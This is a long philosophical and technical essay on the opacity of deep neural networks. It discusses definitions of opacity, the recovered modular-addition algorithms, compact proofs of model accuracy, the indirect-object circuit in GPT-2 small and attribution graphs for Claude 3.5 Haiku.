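Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it produces its outputs from its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. Søgaard compares these with two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, either by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms who had cancer.

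To find the causes of opacity, Søgaard considers five common properties of deep networks: size, continuous values, nonlinear functions, hidden units without a defined meaning, and incremental training on small random batches of data. He imagines adding each property to a model that people generally consider transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of questions), and asks whether the model would become opaque.

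Søgaard identifies size as a sufficient cause of inference-opacity, since no reader could follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions. Nonlinearity does not cause it, because decision trees are already nonlinear and ReLU works like a tax that applies only above a threshold. A few hidden variables do not cause it either. He traces training-opacity to incremental training, unless the method guarantees the same result whatever the order of the data. Otherwise, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order.

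Søgaard separates the two kinds of opacity with a thought experiment. By extraordinary luck, the random weights a network starts with could be identical to the final weights of a trained network. The two networks would then be equally difficult to read, although one had not been trained on any data. Inference-opacity therefore does not depend on a network's history. For the same reason, a complete account of how InceptionV1 detects curves might not identify which training images made it do so.

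Søgaard then proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. He makes a strong case that size matters, but the number of parameters is a crude measure of size. A network with a billion weights is easy to explain if all but ten of them are zero. Søgaard partly allows for this when he notes that some problems have no sparse solution, meaning one that depends on only a few variables. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest adequate description of the network.

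He suggests looking for such a description by minimising

Σ ℓ(yᵃ, yᵒ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀.

The first term adds up the differences between the outputs of a small approximation, yᵃ, and those of the original network, yᵒ. The second counts the approximation's non-zero parameters, and λ sets the weight given to size. Søgaard compares the trade-off to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. But the formula compares only outputs, so a small model that reached the same answers through a different computation would score perfectly on the first term.

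The philosopher Florian Boge adds another kind of opacity, which concerns what a network has learned from its data. Physicists might know exactly which neurons combine to classify a particle collision and still not recognise the physical quantity those neurons track. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) later addressed the subject in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. Some of the confusion comes from how writers use the word "opaque". Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that they apply it sometimes to a model and sometimes to its computational elements, and that they may mean either a property of the system or the situation of the people who use it.

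### Relevant elements larger than a weight

If opacity is ignorance of relevant elements, what an explanation must reveal depends on how large an element may be. Greif (2022) argues that people should look for the relevant elements of AI models on several levels above the computational one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use a similar idea to argue for interpretability research. They adopt Humphreys' definition and take a relevant element to be any robust pattern that underlies or maintains a system's behaviour and matters to an agent's goals. Researchers who discover such a pattern reduce the opacity, even if they never look at most of the individual weights.

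Kästner and Crook's main example is the circuit behind InceptionV1's curve detectors. It runs through five early layers and includes about 50,000 parameters, but they treat it as one relevant element. Olah's team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple filters for edges and stripes feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for clear lines and early curves, and these combine into full curve detectors. The team also ruled out the possibility that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects, by showing that they responded to curves in artificial images whatever the colour or fill.

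Kästner and Crook also describe CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted the mistake. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. Anyone who knows about these neurons can answer the kind of what-if question that Susan could not.

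A critic can reply that choosing larger elements changes the question. Humphreys said that no human can "examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind a simulation's output. Someone who can describe the curve circuit in a few sentences has not examined its 50,000 parameters. They can explain how the network detects curves, but not why one neuron's activation was exactly 0.731. If people could choose elements freely, they could treat a whole language model as one element that turns text into probabilities, and the model would be transparent by definition.

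One problem with defining relevance by the agent's goals, as Beisbart notes, is that a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked. Kästner and Crook come close to accepting this consequence when they say that people may consider fewer elements relevant in low-stakes systems.

The critic is right that the question changes, but the more detailed question is not always the one that matters. Predicting that CLIP will misread a label does not require the third decimal place of an activation. Sometimes, though, small details decide the outcome. If a model gives one word a score of 5.02 and another 5.00, an account that ignores contributions of up to 0.05 cannot explain why the first word scored higher. The size of an explanation's elements should therefore depend on the question. Researchers should fix the question before they look for a circuit, because otherwise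 they could always choose one that their circuit happens to answer. They must also show that the details they leave out of a large element do not affect the answer.

### Coverage, surveyability and warrant

Any proposed explanation of a network must therefore pass three tests. The first is coverage, the share of the network's behaviour and internal computation that the explanation accounts for. Coverage of the two can differ, since a rule that correctly predicts every output may not describe any of the internal computation.

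The second test is surveyability, which here applies to the explanation rather than to the raw arithmetic.

The third is warrant, the grounds for believing the explanation is true, including the tests and tools behind it. Above all, warrant requires evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what the network computes.

An explanation can pass two of these tests and fail the other. A full record of a large network's weights and activations omits nothing and leaves little room for doubt, but nobody can survey it. The account of the curve circuit is short and well tested, but it covers only a small part of InceptionV1. A researcher could also look at the images that most activate each neuron and invent a short, complete explanation of the network with no good reason to believe it.

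Different readings of opacity make different demands:

| Source of opacity | What the explanation must cover | What a human must survey | What provides the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant element that someone does not know (Humphreys' definition) | Every relevant element | All of them, if one person must know them all | Whatever turns beliefs about the elements into knowledge |
| A step that someone cannot access or check (Durán and Formanek's definition) | Every step of the justification | Every step | The check itself |
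| An unknown algorithm (functional opacity) | The rule for all inputs | The rule, but not all the arithmetic | Evidence that the network follows the rule |
| No general reason for the outputs (inference-opacity) | Inputs in general | Enough to give the reason on inspection | Evidence that this is the real reason |
| Difficulty in understanding why an outcome arose | Typical outcomes and nearby variations | Enough to predict the effect of a change | Successful predictions and other evidence |

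The most important question for the dispute over circuits is how much of a network an explanation must cover. Explaining 90 per cent of a network would not refute essential opacity on either of the first two definitions, but it could remove a great deal of opacity on Beisbart's graded account. People who disagree about whether a circuit has made a network "less opaque" may simply be using different definitions.

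Warrant becomes a separate problem only when someone replaces the network's own steps with a shorter account that is easier to survey. Repeating every multiplication would check the run itself, but a person who studies a circuit needs evidence that the simplification left out nothing important.

### One expert or a community

The definitions given by Humphreys and by Durán and Formanek concern what a single agent can know or check. In the philosophy of mathematics, by contrast, Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if members of the mathematical community can definitively check it, even if no single mathematician checks all of it, as Beisbart reports. Kästner and Crook likewise describe the discovery of relevant patterns as a collective effort that depends on shared skills, tools and concepts.

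A group can easily share the work of checking. Suppose researchers explain a network as 1,000 circuits and want to know which pairs interfere with each other. At ten minutes for each of the 499,500 pairs, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 42 years, while a hundred people would finish in about five months. Circuits might also interact in threes. Checking the roughly 166 million possible triples at the same rate would take one person about 14,000 years.

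Understanding is harder to divide. If a thousand specialists know one circuit each, the group may have every piece of the explanation while no member can say how the pieces produce an answer. They would be in Susan's position, except that none of them would know all the steps. Beisbart mentions the philosopher Cyrille Imbert's related observation that experts from several fields can build a simulation together, although expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole.

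A reasonable standard lets knowledge of the details be divided among the community, but requires at least one person to be able to survey an overview in which each circuit appears as a single step with a known function. That person has to rely on colleagues for what happens inside the circuits, and this reliance is part of the warrant for the explanation, just as an engineer's confidence in a bridge rests partly on other people's tests of the steel. Someone who holds the stricter standard that a single person must know every element can still call the network essentially opaque to each of its investigators, but would have to say the same of many large scientific projects that involve no neural networks.

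### What one transparent network would refute

Humphreys, like Durán and Formanek, says that *most* computational processes are essentially opaque, and Durán and Formanek's own "hello world" program is an exception. A single exception therefore refutes only the stronger claim that *all* trained networks are essentially opaque to humans. A network of one neuron with two weights is such an exception, since anyone who can multiply can understand it.

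A single transparent network is weak evidence against the claim that most networks are essentially opaque. If researchers fully explained 20 networks out of 10,000, the other 9,980 could still be essentially opaque. The meaning of "most" also depends on whether we count networks or runs. Small classroom exercises might make up a large share of all networks ever trained, while a few popular language models might account for a large share of all runs.

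A more interesting claim, between "all" and "most", is that every capable network above a certain size, such as a billion parameters, is essentially opaque to humans. "Capable" excludes unusual cases such as a network with only ten non-zero weights. A complete, surveyable and well-supported explanation of one network in this class would refute the claim, but an explanation of a single circuit in that network would not.

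Failed attempts to explain a network prove much less than a success would, since someone may still succeed later.

A general method for explaining networks would do more to remove opacity than a long list of explanations of individual networks. If researchers had a procedure that reliably produced complete and surveyable explanations for every network of a certain kind, no network of that kind would be essentially opaque, not even one that nobody had analysed yet.

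## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

The best candidate for a fully understood trained network is a small transformer that does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. Given 50 and 80, it should answer 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and claimed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to have worked out its whole algorithm.

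The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights. Only 12,769 inputs are possible, and the researchers trained it on 30 per cent of them. It then answered nearly all the others correctly, which it could not have done by memorising the training examples.

A person doing one multiplication per weight, at one multiplication a second, could check a single run in about eight working days. A single run was therefore never essentially opaque by Durán and Formanek's standard. Checking all 12,769 runs would take about 274 years at eight hours a day, so one person could not check the network's behaviour as a whole without a shorter method.

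### Addition on a circle

The recovered algorithm places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. The angle from each number to the next is w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 1, this angle is about 3.19 degrees.

1. The embedding (the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors) gives each input n the coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). With k = 1, the number 50 sits at 159.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.935, 0.354), and 80 sits at 254.9 degrees, with coordinates (−0.261, −0.965).

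2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points using the identities

 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 50 and 80 this gives (0.586, 0.811), the point at 54.2 degrees, which is the position of 17. The network never divides by 113, because a full turn of the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113.

3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score

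 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

 This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less for every other c.

4. The network does this for several values of k at once and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the answer 17 scores 1 and the answer 18 scores about 0.998. To put 17 ahead by 10 points, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500. Another frequency would only change which wrong answer comes close. With k = 14, for instance, 18 drops to 0.712 but 25 rises to 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the scores would be:

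| Answer | k = 1 alone | k = 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the right answer leads by at least 2.4 points. The waves all peak at 17 and mostly cancel elsewhere.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present in the embedding, and later parts of the network make significant use of five. The weights connecting the neurons to the scores are almost entirely sines and cosines of the same five frequencies. Subtracting those waves leaves a remainder less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the original matrix.

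If the network uses the identities in the second step, certain combinations of neuron activations should vary as cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). These functions account for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the ten combinations identified from the output weights. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

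Finally, the researchers interfered with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased its error. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the parts that the algorithm leaves out were slightly harmful. When the researchers blocked the ten combinations of neurons, the network did worse than random guessing. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, its error rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy did not change.

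Nanda and colleagues also used the same five frequencies to track how the algorithm developed during training. The network fitted its examples early but failed on new pairs for thousands of rounds, then improved abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking. At each stage they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well without them. For the first 1,400 rounds it memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. Between then and round 9,400 the circular algorithm formed, although performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance jumped only afterwards, while the memorised solution was disappearing. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does.

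This makes the network less training-opaque in Søgaard's sense, though the researchers could define their measures only after they understood the finished network. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It is less clear why training produces circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of two-layer networks from training to the finished model, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, published later that year, says that earlier work has not fully answered the question.

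### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59, and some seemed to use a different algorithm. They named the algorithm described above the Clock. It requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention can do. But in one of their models attention was constant, so it could only average the two points. They named this model's method the Pizza because it works inside the circle rather than on its edge.

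The midpoint between 50 and 80 on the circle for 113 lies at 207.1 degrees, 0.672 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 after a full turn, which again is where 17 sits. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. The price is that the score now depends on how far apart the inputs are:

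score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

When the inputs are 50 and 80, the right answer scores 0.672 instead of 1. The numbers 50 and 106 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre and the right answer, 43, scores only 0.014. A network can reduce this problem by using several frequencies, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their constant-attention model to one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of inputs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4 per cent correctly. In tests on single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the model's scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

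Later work casts doubt on the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each supposed type. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted the neurons' inputs to ReLU. In both networks the points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than lying on the edge of a circle, as the Clock predicts. They also trained hundreds of networks and found hardly any difference between those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

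These experiments used a modulus of 59 rather than 113, so they do not directly show what happens inside the original network. But that network used ordinary attention, the kind that was thought to produce Clocks. If the result carries over, Nanda's team were right that the network starts with circles and ends with a sum of cosines, but wrong about how it gets from one to the other.

Their tests could easily have missed such a mistake, because a formula can fit a network's outputs well even when it misdescribes the steps that produce them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with constant attention, which has to average its inputs, and found that the Clock formula still fitted its final scores better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons also carry a weaker signal at double the main frequency, which makes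 up for the low scores of nearly opposite pairs.

Yip and colleagues also filled a gap. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In the averaging networks, the neurons of one frequency differ mainly in their phase φ, an angle that shifts each neuron's wave, and these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

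∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. In the network that they studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent.

A more abstract description may cover all these cases. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and the two sets share only that number. In the networks, each frequency favours a set of candidates close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues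 prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the handful of frequencies that researchers keep finding. They also report the same pattern in networks of up to four layers.

Three years of further study have changed the account of the algorithm's middle step but not the general idea. Someone who only wants to know why the network answers 17 can ignore the change, but it matters for understanding what a particular neuron contributes.

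### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose testing an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network is accurate. If the explanation captures what the network does, the proof should be much shorter than a check of every input. This test is stricter than replacing parts of the network with approximations and measuring the average error, which does not settle how much the neglected parts could matter.

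These networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The 151 trained networks have an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so a number four below the maximum gets about 1/140 as much attention as the maximum. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number.

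There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head produces a weighted average. Because of this, if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, made of the maximum, the final number and at most one other value, it is also right on inputs that mix several other values. To cover the input 9, 30, 52, 17, the proof only has to check inputs made from 52, 17 and 9, and inputs made from 52, 17 and 30. Still shorter proofs use the fact that numbers well below the maximum get very little attention. Such a proof treats these numbers as a single case and covers them all by using the most harmful one.

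The table below gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks and how long a person would need, working without rest at one operation a second.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 4.5 million years |
| The separate paths through the network | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 1 year |
| The pattern of attention as well | about 2²¹ | 70.2% | 24 days |

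A shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy for the same network, because it must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unchecked. Gross's team compared 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter proofs generally left less of the network unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

Small errors with no recognisable pattern prevent the proofs from being shortened further. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which can raise or lower a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, their total will usually be no more than 0.1 or 0.2. But a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for a total of 1, so it cannot guarantee that an answer ahead by 0.5 stays ahead. In a real network, such errors also pass through several matrices, and the worst case grows at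 each one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true one, which made the guarantee worthless.

They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a person could know what every part of a network does and still have no brief way to show that the errors are harmless. Yip's team had the same problem with their rectangles. The true error was 3 to 5 per cent, but the best upper bound they could guarantee without trying every input was 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency.

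*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a harder task. Its networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Researchers had already published two rival explanations of such networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as multiplying matrices and treats the trigonometric algorithm for addition as a special case. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons sort the rearrangements into families. Wu's team could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation.

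Their own explanation combines elements of both. Proofs based on it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For about half of the networks, the proofs gave no guarantee. Inspection showed that many of these networks departed from the explanation, so the failed proofs had correctly identified networks that the researchers did not understand.

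Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions Stander's team had used to support their account, but on a network for which the account could not be true. The results again seemed to support it, so an explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. A good guarantee from a short proof is stronger support, but a poor guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the researchers may have been too cautious when they turned the explanation into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way of grading any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

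### What a full recovery proves

The explanation of the addition network is clearly surveyable, because anyone who knows what a sine is can follow 50 + 80 from start to finish with a pocket calculator.

The recovered algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but 79 of the network's 512 neurons do not meet the researchers' standard of fit. When they replaced the network's scores with the five-wave formula, the error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The network therefore also does something that the formula leaves out, even if it matters very little.

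Warrant is the hardest of the three tests to meet, even for these small networks. Nanda's team could try every input, and their evidence from weights, activations and ablations agreed, but later researchers have given good reasons to doubt the middle step. Yip's guarantee covers only that step, in other networks, and does not cover the accuracy of a whole network.

These results still refute Duede's argument that a deep network's algorithm is unknowable because it developed during training. The addition network developed its algorithm during training, and researchers have recovered at least its outline. McCracken's team found the same outline in networks with four layers, which answers the possible objection that a one-layer network is not deep. If larger networks are essentially opaque, the reason must be something other than their having been trained.

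The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are better evidence against Durán and Formanek's version of the claim. A person would need millions of years to check the brute-force proof but could check the 95 per cent proof in about three years of eight-hour days. The shorter proof starts from the network's actual weights, and its guarantee holds whether or not the explanation behind it is true, because a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. It therefore justifies a conclusion about this very network, even if a defender of essential opacity might call it a different process. It does not identify the inputs that make up the remaining 5 per cent, so it will not satisfy people who demand a justification of every output.

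All of these networks had features that made them unusually easy to explain. The addition network has about 226,000 weights, while a model with 175 billion has more than 700,000 times as many. Researchers could run the addition network on every input, which is impossible for a language model. They also knew in advance exactly what counted as a right answer. A proof of accuracy needs such a definition, and nobody has one for a good summary or a helpful reply.

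The mathematics was also familiar. When Nanda's team saw repeating patterns in the weights, they could use Fourier analysis, the standard method for breaking a pattern into waves, and trigonometric identities taught in school. An equally small network that used a method unlike anything in mathematics might have been much harder to understand.

Finally, the addition network performs only one task, using a single circuit. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, that their own analysis took much manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

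## Circuits in language models and how much they explain

Researchers could run the addition network on every input, but they cannot do this with a language model, so they began with single, narrow tasks. The circuit they have studied most is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

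In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The team tested the model on 100,000 sentences, made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3 per cent of them. The average margin was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the other.

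A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do the equivalent:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* obtain the same information by a longer route, with the help of *previous token heads*.
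2. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and pass it to the queries of the next group, which then attends less to "John".
3. Three *name mover heads* attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The team worked backwards from the output with path patching, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They also simulated full attention to a name to test whether the heads worked as proposed. Each name mover ranked that name among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

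The duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, rather than the name itself. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with different positions, the margin fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

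Two further heads, the *negative name movers*, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. To the team's surprise, disabling all three name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5 per cent, because the last eight heads, the *backup name movers*, did the copying instead. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them.

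### Faithful on average, but incomplete

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. The circuit's margin was then 3.10, 87 per cent of the full model's. They call this measure faithfulness, although it compares only outputs.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did even better on this test. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. But the smaller circuit leaves out heads that the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy disables the circuit but not the model.

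A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps. But when the team searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to the removed set, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups in no recognisable pattern. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. It passed the test of *minimality*, which requires every head to matter. Removing any one head changed the margin by at least 1 per cent of its original size once the researchers had removed suitable others.

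The account also led to a successful prediction, the kind of evidence a what-if standard of understanding requires. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it favour the wrong name more often. The researchers added a sentence that named her again, for example to say that Mary had a good day, before the part where John gave something away. The wrong name then scored higher than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. In control passages that repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

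The circuit covers very little of GPT-2 small. It contains 18 per cent of the heads, but each only at particular places in the sentence, so it includes just 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. The analysis leaves the feed-forward layers running without explaining them, though they hold about two thirds of the weights inside the model's layers. The model needs these layers for the task, since it failed when the team knocked out all but the first of them. The 87 per cent is therefore a share of one margin, measured on 15 templates with most of the model's weights working as usual.

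### What the score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that other reasonable tests of the same circuit give very different scores. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The result worries them because this version of the test best matches what Wang's team claimed. The scores fell when they ablated every token position, or when they substituted activations from another sentence instead of an average. Position also matters in the search for circuits,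 and Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise existing methods for ignoring it.

The score also depends on whether researchers average the margins first or calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives the circuit 100 per cent. The second gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang's team averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

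The scores behind the average also varied widely between sentences. A few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The circuit therefore may not explain why GPT-2 small gave a particular answer.

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different tasks. Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another. Miller and colleagues show this effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a program had compiled it into the weights. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens,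 which are the same for every input. The connection was essential when its activations were replaced with zeros, but superfluous when they were replaced with activations from other inputs. The circuits with and without the connection are both correct, but for different tasks, so a figure such as 87 per cent means little unless researchers also say how they obtained it.

### A replacement with more readable parts

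In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that covers the feed-forward layers and can start from any prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a *replacement model*, which is the original model with a more readable substitute for its feed-forward layers. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of the feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing its own input. Its units, which the researchers call features, read the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

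a(k) = JumpReLU(W(k) · x(k))

ŷ(m) = W(1→m) · a(1) + W(2→m) · a(2) + … + W(m→m) · a(m)

Here x(k) is the running sum at layer k, a(k) lists the activations of the features that take x(k) as input, and ŷ(m) is the predicted output of the feed-forward part of layer m. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training favors accurate predictions with few active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. In the test model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got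 right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them.

To explain the response to a particular prompt, the researchers correct these errors. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add back whatever the transcoder missed. If the true value at some point is 2.0 and the features supply 1.6, an *error node*, which has no inputs and no interpretation, supplies the remaining 0.4. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence of understanding.

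The researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each edge shows one node's direct contribution to another, calculated as the first node's activation times a weight. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the edges leading into a feature add up exactly to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness, the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for. It fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to fit on a page therefore leaves out more.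 To make the graph readable, the researchers also group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

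In the graph's two-step route, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use both routes.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced.

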